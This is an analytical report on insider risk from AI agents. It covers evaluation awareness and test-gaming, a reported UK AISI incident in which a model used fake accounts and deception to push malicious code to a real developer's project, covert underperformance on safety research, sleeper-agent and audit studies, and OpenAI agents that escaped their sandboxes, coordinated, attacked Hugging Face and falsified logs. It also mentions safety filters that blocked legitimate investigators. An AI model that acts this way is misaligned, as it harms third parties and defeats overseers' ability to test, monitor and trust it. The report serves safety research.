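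Reviewers cannot keep up with agents by checking every action. Suppose an agent takes one action per second, or 86,400 a day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can check 960 in an eight-hour shift, so one agent would need 90 reviewers. Checking a random 1% of actions would need only one reviewer and would probably reveal a habit of misconduct, but would miss a single harmful act 99 times out of 100.

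Review can be made manageable by letting the agent carry out harmless actions freely and requiring approval only for the riskiest one in a thousand, which leaves the reviewer about 86 decisions a day. But someone must first sort the actions correctly, and an agent could still do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. Automated monitors can read everything at the agent's speed, and Pistillo and colleagues want monitors to block harmful actions as well as report them. However, a monitor that is a copy of the agent would share its faults.

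Monitoring is easier with AI in one respect, because an AI agent acts through software and its operator can record every command and message if the system is set up properly. Ten of the Defense Department offenders memorised information and passed it on later, which no bag search or network log would have caught. But AI agents can act quickly, which weakens any monitoring that depends on people reading logs afterwards and strengthens the case for access restrictions and for automatic monitoring that can stop an action before it takes effect.

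### Whether a model can intend harm

The comparison might seem to fail if AI models cannot intend anything, and Martin and Mercer have changed their emphasis on this point. In January 2025 they wrote, in RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, that AI systems can cause harm intentionally, for example after a hostile state has subverted them. In a later article they are more doubtful, writing that misleading output from language models is not a sign of deceitful intent, because the models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. What looks like calculated deceit may result from statistical prediction applied to an ambiguous instruction.

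One of Martin and Mercer's examples is a model that played the part of a stock trader. It traded on an inside tip, although it had been told that the company disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason from its manager. They suggest that the disapproval had no bearing on how the model pursued its goal of making money. That may explain the trade, but it is less clear why a model unaffected by the disapproval would hide its reason from the manager.

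Pistillo and colleagues avoid the question of intent. The official US definition of insider risk covers harm that someone does "wittingly or unwittingly", so carelessness and honest mistakes already count. An agency has to manage a model that leaks secrets whether or not the leak is intentional. Martin and Mercer take a similar position, since they recommend precautions despite their doubts and accept that "intent" in a model could refer to its design, its instructions or behaviour that nobody foresaw.

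The reply is a good reason to act, but the distinction still matters. Tests can measure how often a careless model errs, but they may reveal nothing about one that behaves well only when observed. Restrictions may also affect the two differently. A careless model that can't open a locked folder will probably report an error, while one pursuing a goal may look for another way in. Testers can study both patterns without first deciding whether the model is conscious.

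## Testing AI models that can tell they are being tested

Claude Mythos 5 had a good record when Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, deployed it in June 2026. In Anthropic's own tests, it behaved about as well as the company's Opus 4.8 model and better than most earlier ones. A month later, during a cybersecurity test in Britain, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose owner had nothing to do with the test.

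Anthropic's tests had not included a situation like the one in Britain. AI models are also getting better at recognising tests, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in real work, even when the situations look alike.

### What a model's record consists of

Most of a new model's record comes from behavioural tests. Testers put the model in an invented situation, often a simulated workplace, and record what it does. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can find a flaw in a program. Alignment tests look for misaligned conduct, meaning conduct the developers did not intend. For these, testers have to establish whether a model will actually misbehave when it gets the chance, which UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring capability. Developers publish many of the results in a system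 card, which is similar to a model card but longer.

An audit for hidden aims is closer to an investigation. The auditors don't know what, if anything, is wrong with the model. They question it, search its training data or examine its internal workings for an aim that its ordinary answers don't reveal.

The rest of the record is logs of real use, which can contradict the test results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

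Tests can also find problems before a model is released. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises before its public release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

### How testers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so testers can count the runs in which the reasoning mentions a test. They can also ask the model afterwards what it thinks the task was for. The two methods can give very different answers. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used both on Mythos 5 in simulated exercises for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model's reasoning raised the possibility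 of an alignment test in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked, it identified the exercise as an alignment test in 45%.

The true level could be above or below either figure. A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and asking a model about the purpose of a task may prompt a suspicion it did not have while working.

The result of a test also depends on what the model suspects. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at AISI, distinguish suspicion that the surroundings are simulated from suspicion that somebody is testing the model's alignment. A model that thinks a website is fake may attack it more readily, since no real person would suffer, and the test will then overstate the danger. If the model thinks somebody is judging its conduct, it may behave better than usual, which will make the test understate the danger. In the AISI exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated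 in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 24%, and each of the other models tested did so in fewer than 10%.

The trend seems to be continuing. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

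Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert misconduct fell roughly thirtyfold, but the models often realised that the researchers were testing their alignment, which made it hard to tell how much of the improvement would last outside the tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, testers will see misconduct in 1% of runs, a twentieth of the rate in real use. If it recognises every test, they will see none.

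Models also sometimes mistake real use for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that in 0.76% of internal traffic from real use, a model's reasoning suggested that it thought it was in a simulation. At that rate, a model would make this mistake 7,600 times in a million tasks. A model that misbehaves whenever it believes it is in a simulation will therefore sometimes misbehave in real use.

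### What Mythos 5 did in July 2026

The incident in Britain happened in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player has to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of those runs, models took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that the exercise did not permit. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

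In the worst run, Mythos 5 began with permitted methods and failed. It then concluded that the target network obtained software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and looked for a project there to tamper with. It chose one belonging to a real developer. Mythos 5 opened an account under a false identity, submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When an outside programmer warned that the code was harmful, the model called it an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to put the malicious part back. The developer never approved the change, and the model continued until the run reached its length limit.

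Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempts caused no real-world damage.

AISI's test setup made the incident possible. The testers had left the internet connected and switched off the filters that normally block hacking because they wanted to know what the models could do. Some exercises also mistakenly prohibited the only intended route to the solution. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with these faulty instructions. According to The Record, AISI asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

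Because of these conditions, the incident is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would attack somebody in ordinary use. It is better evidence of what the model does when it is stuck on a hard task and a harmful way forward is available. Even if the model acted only because the conditions gave it the opportunity, it still took the harmful action.

### Replaying the decision with the facts made plain

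Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the testers had invented them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional scenario. If the model had made an honest mistake about the facts, correcting that mistake should have stopped it.

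Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the run. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They had 16 possible edits, each suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the responses of websites and people, so nothing reached the outside world. They ran 25 replays with no edits, 25 with two, and so on up to all 16.

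Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, so the added facts made no visible difference. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, and some replays ended without an attempt to deliver the code.

The edits did change the model's answers. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, about four edits were enough for it to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. An examiner who only interviewed the model would have concluded that it understood the situation and could be trusted to stop.

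In another 25 replays, the researchers added a section to the summary, headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which stated that the people were real and out of scope. The model still attacked in three. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but it is clearly much lower than the rate without the order. Mythos 5 therefore mostly followed an explicit prohibition, although it had not acted on the facts that would have led a considerate person to the same decision. An operator takes less risk by listing what a model must not touch than by relying on the model to work that out, but disconnecting the internet is safer than either.

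Other models showed the same gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in replays where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The finding depends partly on how the question was worded, since the gap was clear in three models, all Anthropic's, when they were asked only whether the developer was real.

### Reasoning towards a convenient conclusion

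Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning" as the explanation, meaning that the model leaned towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They asked Mythos 5 whether the developer was real and compared its arguments with a list of 15 that they considered clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the testers had staged the project, although many human programmers use such assistants. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the target could not be an outsider. That argument assumes the attack was part of the exercise, which was the point in question.

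Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. If Mythos 5 were merely bad at weighing evidence, some of its mistakes should have favoured the opposite conclusion. It also made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. As its attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the developer was simulated. But another Claude model judged what Mythos 5 had seen during the attack, and found that it was evidence against simulation in 18 of 25 replays and evidence for it in only one.

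The researchers call their evidence about causes relatively indirect. They relied heavily on the model's own words and did not know in detail how Anthropic had trained it.

Anthropic reached a similar view in an assessment, published in September 2026, of four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In July the company had said that the first three incidents happened because Claude took its targets to be part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation as too strong, because it was based on the model's own account of its beliefs.

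Two of its findings support the change of view. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown the same computer output without the history of the task. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

In another of the four incidents, an unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, realised that they were real and stopped at once. When Anthropic reran the episode from the same point, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. A single good outcome may therefore be weak evidence that a model will show restraint.

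None of this shows that a model concealed its intent. In its September assessment, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. In the British case, Mythos 5 did deceive people, but apparently to win the exercise. A model's record can still mislead without a secret plan, if the model has a habit that the tests never brought out. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

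### Why newer models attacked less

To find out how common such attacks were, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each one started the model with a summary of failed attempts, so it was already stuck. They recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise and, if it didn't, what explanation it gave in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
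|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

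The two models with zeros in the table held back for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if the attack were easier or if it were more skilled. Its successors are more skilled and did attack. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the target was off limits. By the rule of three, its 300 runs without an attack are still compatible with a rate of up to 1%, or up to 3% if the 100 exercises are the proper unit. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low, because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of room for its own text.

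Anthropic's three newest models in the table, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, attacked far less than Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was an alignment test. The two organisations explain the improvement differently.

Anthropic suggests that better training contributed. In its September assessment, it reported that biased reasoning, its name for much the same fault as motivated reasoning, had generally declined across its released models. In an experiment, it also added more alignment exercises to a model's training, and biased reasoning became rarer on a test that the training had not included. This is direct evidence that training can reduce the fault, although a model might recognise that test as a test too.

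AISI interprets the improvement more cautiously. If newer models are better at spotting alignment tests, they might attack less in the exercises without having become any safer elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues read the Opus 5.5 replays by hand and found that the model generally did not attack when it suspected a test of its alignment. They conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

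A rough calculation suggests that awareness could explain all of the newer models' lower attack rates only if they recognised nearly every exercise. Suppose they would still attack in 60% of the runs where they suspected nothing, as Mythos 5 did overall, and never when they suspected a test. Opus 5 would then have to recognise more than 98% of the exercises, and Mythos 5.1 more than 99%. That seems unlikely, but it can't be ruled out, because the models could recognise some tests without saying so. Both explanations are probably partly right. Even a much smaller role for awareness could matter a great deal. If Opus 5 recognised 90% of the exercises and never attacked in those, its overall attack rate of 1% would mean that it attacked in 10% of the exercises it took to be real.

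Anthropic's simulated version of the Python incident is another reason not to rely on the low figures. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which scored 1% and 0.3% in AISI's exercises, did so in roughly 30%. In every harmful case, the newer models had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate the danger in real use, while the 1% figure may understate it. Both comparisons support the claim that the newer models attack less than Mythos 5 when tested, but an operator could not use either to predict how often they would attack in real work.

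### Good work on one subject and poor work on another

A model's record on one kind of work may also fail to predict its behavior on another, because the model treats some kinds of work differently. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

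To measure this, OpenAI presented matched coding tasks as either safety research or capabilities research, meaning research to make AI more powerful. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain Astra's gap.

A supervisor would hardly notice this in daily work. GPT-6 Astra failed most items under either description, 90% under one and 84% under the other. A single failure is only 1.07 times as likely when the model is holding back, so it is almost no evidence that the model is doing so. If the items were independent, a supervisor would need about 490 under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed it too, and the company needed a controlled comparison to find what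 it could not see in individual transcripts.

The underperformance coincided with ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI accepts that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. That makes the model's reluctance easier to understand, but if it had refused, the researchers would have known it was not doing the work. A poor result presented as a real effort could mislead them about whether an idea works. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

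An earlier AISI study was more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. It found no confirmed case of sabotage, although two Claude models frequently refused tasks. Those were older models, so the two results don't conflict, but they show how quickly such findings can go out of date. A laboratory that had read the earlier result as a general clearance for coding assistants would have had no reason to run OpenAI's comparison.

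### Where testing does tell models apart

The case for keeping records is that tests reveal large differences in how models behave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rates were much higher for Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

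A company that needs honest work would be foolish to ignore a nearly eightyfold difference between models. It also cannot judge a model by its maker, since two of Google's models differ almost eightfold.

High cheating rates on the tracker are more reliable evidence than low ones. A model that cheated in 62.8% of runs did cheat, whether or not it suspected a test. A low rate could come from a trustworthy model or from one that noticed the test. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, and its system card reports more signs of evaluation awareness. Its low rate also may not carry over to other kinds of conduct. GPT-6 Astra, one of its immediate predecessors, tried to deliver malicious code in about a third of AISI's exercises, and OpenAI found that the two models scored about the same on most of its alignment tests. Like a criminal-record check, the tracker is therefore better suited to ruling out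 bad models than to certifying good ones.

Audits have had some success with a harder problem, finding an aim that a model hides. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would reward, including the system's known errors, and to avoid admitting this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it. The team that failed could only converse with the model, while the others could also examine its internals and training data.

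Later work shows how much this depends on effort and on the kind of fault. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same model to an AI auditor, which found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts. Pooling many separate investigations raised this to 42%. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team train models to underperform on purpose and a second team try to tell them from honest ones, which it could not do reliably. Extra training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved honest models, which led to false alarms. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, where the monitors struggled to tell poor effort from a hard task.

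In all these audits, the organisers knew the right answer because somebody had planted the fault. Nobody knows the right answer for a real model, so an audit that finds nothing may have missed a hidden aim.

### From planted triggers to recognised tests

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which Martin and Mercer cite, made this worry concrete with models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted weaknesses when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived safety training best in the largest models. Training the models on examples that provoked bad behaviour sometimes made the problem worse, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and looked safe when it was absent.

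Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a hidden rule into their models. They showed that safety training may fail to remove such a rule, but they did not show that ordinary training produces one.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a simple measurement of these models' internal activity could predict, almost without error, when one was about to misbehave. They cautioned that this might be easy only because the models had been deliberately trained to misbehave.

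The position in 2026 is worse in one way, because newer models can identify alignment tests without being trained to look for a trigger, whereas in 2024 researchers had to supply an artificial cue such as the date. A model would need this ability to behave well only when tested, although having it does not mean that a model uses it that way. The position is better in that the serious misconduct testers have since documented looks different from the sleeper experiment. Mythos 5 got stuck and then reasoned its way into an attack without waiting for a signal, and investigators could later read and replay that reasoning.

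### What would make a record informative

Good conduct in a test is better evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model cannot tell the two apart. Replays of real work are a promising way to make tests harder to recognize, because they start from a situation that arose in real use. AISI's replays worked well enough with most models, but GPT-6 Astra detected the simulated responses so often that the researchers left it out of their main comparison. They are now trying to make the simulations more realistic.

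Realism can also make a test more dangerous. The most realistic test in this episode was the original one in July, which had a live internet connection and a real developer at the other end. AISI no longer connects such tests to the internet, for good reason. Testers can make a test safe by cutting it off from the outside world, but a capable model may notice any missing connection. For the most dangerous kinds of conduct, a fully convincing test may never be acceptable.

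Evidence from a model's internal activity could help, because testers can use it even when the model knows it is being tested. They can look for activity linked to recognising a test, or suppress that activity and see whether the model behaves differently. When researchers at Anthropic suppressed it in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misconduct became more frequent, according to the model's 2025 system card. The same experiment on Opus 5.5 would provide direct evidence on the disagreement between Anthropic and AISI.

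Written reasoning is easier to read than internal activity but less dependable. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the US security think tank IST, describes a training episode in which an earlier Anthropic model worked out internally how to hide its actions from the grader, without recording this in its written notes. In the September assessment, Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitors also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Measurements of internal activity did somewhat better, but gave only weak evidence that the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

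Logs of real use avoid the problem of realism because the work is real. They can also be very large. After its first incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training. An initial pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. It may have missed others, since an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, and a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share their blind spots.

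Even a very large log of ordinary use leaves gaps. A million days of routine office work reveal little about what a model does when it is stuck on a hacking exercise with the filters off, and such situations are rare in ordinary logs. The model also built up its record with filters and permissions in force, so the record, like the carer's shifts beside a colleague, is weaker evidence of behaviour without those constraints. Developers can partly make up for this by recording what the model attempted as well as what it achieved, including attacks that a filter blocked before they harmed anyone.

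## The OpenAI agents that left their test environment in July 2026

UK AISI's testers had left the internet connected when their test of Mythos 5 went wrong. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a similar hacking test even though it had no direct internet connection. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week later, agents gained administrator control over some of OpenAI's research computers.

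OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It also let in investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a separate summary that their agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, so most of what is known about the controls that failed comes from OpenAI itself.

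### How OpenAI had isolated the agents

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it switched off the filters and left out the instructions that restrain them in commercial use. Preventing harm therefore depended on the test environment. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact other agents. The agents needed to install ordinary software, so they could all reach one internal service that stored software packages, and they got out through it.

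About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

### Warnings in May and June

Agents had misused the package service before. In May, during training, an agent needed a file that it couldn't get, so it left a note in the service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet through the service, and around that time an OpenAI team saw signs of both the notes and the internet access.

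On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over the service. A security monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the test and the improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents carried on for another week, until their heavy use crashed the service on 4 July.

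OpenAI discovered the administrator-level break-in only then. It rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The people leading the response had not realised how significant the agents' messages were. They repaired the server but did not deal with the conduct of the models using it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

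Within about a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

| What the agents did | What should have prevented it | When people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet, 8 July | No direct connection, and the repairs of 5 and 6 July | OpenAI, 19 to 20 July |
| Set up a new message board, 8 July | Separate sandboxes | OpenAI, 19 to 20 July |
| Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's own access restrictions | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July |
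| Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, 19 July | Barriers between the sandboxes and OpenAI's other systems | OpenAI, from an alert that day |

OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests.

The main message board began with one agent asking for help on a task it could not solve. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it, and by 13 July agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face on 11 July, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face server process to having administrator-level access across several groups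 of machines.

Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 the investigators had identified as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the runs, but they don't know what. So the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

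An alert about its own systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July led OpenAI to the answer. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and by 16:00 they controlled one of the machines that the package service ran on. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Some of the agents involved that day ran on a different internal model, which had found and used credentials left behind by the earlier agents, so withdrawing the first model would not have been enough without a thorough clean-up.

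### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited learning about the scorer (the program that marked the test) as a reason, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. An AI model classified the agents' reasons, and the investigators did not check the results closely. In its shorter account, OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more.

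The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes within hours of setting up the board. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a code. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). None of the agents alerted a human. The investigators found at most six that considered doing so, and some of those saw no easy way to reach anyone.

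Several facts suggest that the agents' situation led them into the attack on Hugging Face. They had not set out to attack it. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents also became more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

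Yet the agents then worked around obstacles for days, as Wortley and Smallbone expect of predatory offenders. Although the situation gave them their motive, it does not explain their persistence. Removing the unsolvable tasks would probably have prevented much of the trouble, but a moderate obstacle, enough to put off an opportunistic person, would have achieved little.

The incident was also a poor example of concealed intent. The agents tried to falsify records to fool the scorer and dodged automated security checks, but investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive human reviewers. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. That reasoning would have given a monitor plenty of evidence, but the same monitor might fail against a model that kept its plans out of its reasoning.

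### Whether screening could have predicted it

OpenAI's technical report gives no results from alignment tests run on the internal model before July. The company has since said it will test models throughout their development, including those it uses only internally. The model that drove the attack may therefore have had little formal record to examine.

Earlier agent behavior had given some general warning. OpenAI said it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and pointed to its safety page for GPT-5.6 among others, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. Anyone who knew this record could have expected some agents to cheat on impossible tasks,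 but hundreds of them cooperating against another company would have been much harder to foresee.

The most specific warnings were in the training records. When OpenAI reviewed these after the attack, it found that agents' attempts to probe forbidden parts of their environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards, which made the model more likely to repeat it. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it knew about the attack, so the review doesn't show that an ordinary check in June would have found the same pattern.

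Even without that review, OpenAI had the May sighting, the June alert and the July break-in. The failure to connect these warnings resembles the case of Alexander Jones in Victoria, in which one state's screening authority never saw the suspicions held by another state's police and child-protection service. In OpenAI's case, no law prevented anyone from putting the warnings together.

The training records also make it harder to separate checking the newcomer from controlling the setting. The internal model was in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. Like a badly supervised nursery, a poorly secured training environment provides opportunities to do harm, but it can also teach a model to look for them.

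Testing agents one at a time would have been a poor way to predict what thousands would do together. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board without prompting. A test of 300 separate agents would have a 97% chance of finding none. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and a run of 20,000 would have an 86% chance of including at least one such agent. Once the board existed, most agents that spent time on it joined the attack. Testers could have measured that tendency directly, if they had thought to, by putting an agent among simulated peers that were already misbehaving. If the joining rate had been anywhere near 90%, ten trials would almost certainly have exposed it.

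### Why the controls were not enough

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before using it, but the agents found flaws in the package service that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer knew about. A restriction on internet access depends on the security of every service that an agent can reach and that can itself reach the internet. Blocking the flaw that agents had used in June did little good, because agents with the same tasks and tools found another.

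Sharing discoveries made the barriers much weaker. Suppose an agent has to pass three barriers and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past each. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them passes all three is about 1 in 830,000. If they share everything they find, only one agent has to find a way past each barrier, and the chance of getting past all three is about 34%. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that every discovery works for every agent, but it shows why keeping the agents apart mattered so much. Staff underestimated the message board, perhaps because it seemed harmless compared with a stolen password.

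Monitoring had different weaknesses. The monitoring tool raised the alert in June, but staff misjudged it and let the run continue. The July alert led to action, but that took hours, and agents could do a great deal in that time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that the company's monitoring failed to warn the researchers running the test. That is true of the Hugging Face attack, but better detection would not have helped in June, when staff already had the warning.

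OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI ran both checks itself, after the event. Even a hundredfold reduction, if it applied evenly, would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and one discovery had already spread widely among the agents.

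### What the controls did achieve

Hugging Face's monitoring performed better than OpenAI's. It caught the intrusion, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The security team then asked Anthropic's Claude models to help analyse the attack logs, but safety filters meant to stop hackers blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The team instead used an open-weight Chinese model on its own hardware.

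Some restrictions also limited the damage. Hugging Face's systems blocked some agents' attempts to get wider access, and a change that agents proposed to its private source code never went into use. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Logs were the most useful control after the event, because investigators could match messages on the board to the agents that wrote them and read the reasoning behind them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had logs of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July, while no inquiry into a childcare centre has a comparable record.

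The logs were not entirely reliable, however. Wijk and colleagues found falsified command outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave them, though the cases they found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that no tampering attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile as written, although the graders and monitors may use different logs.

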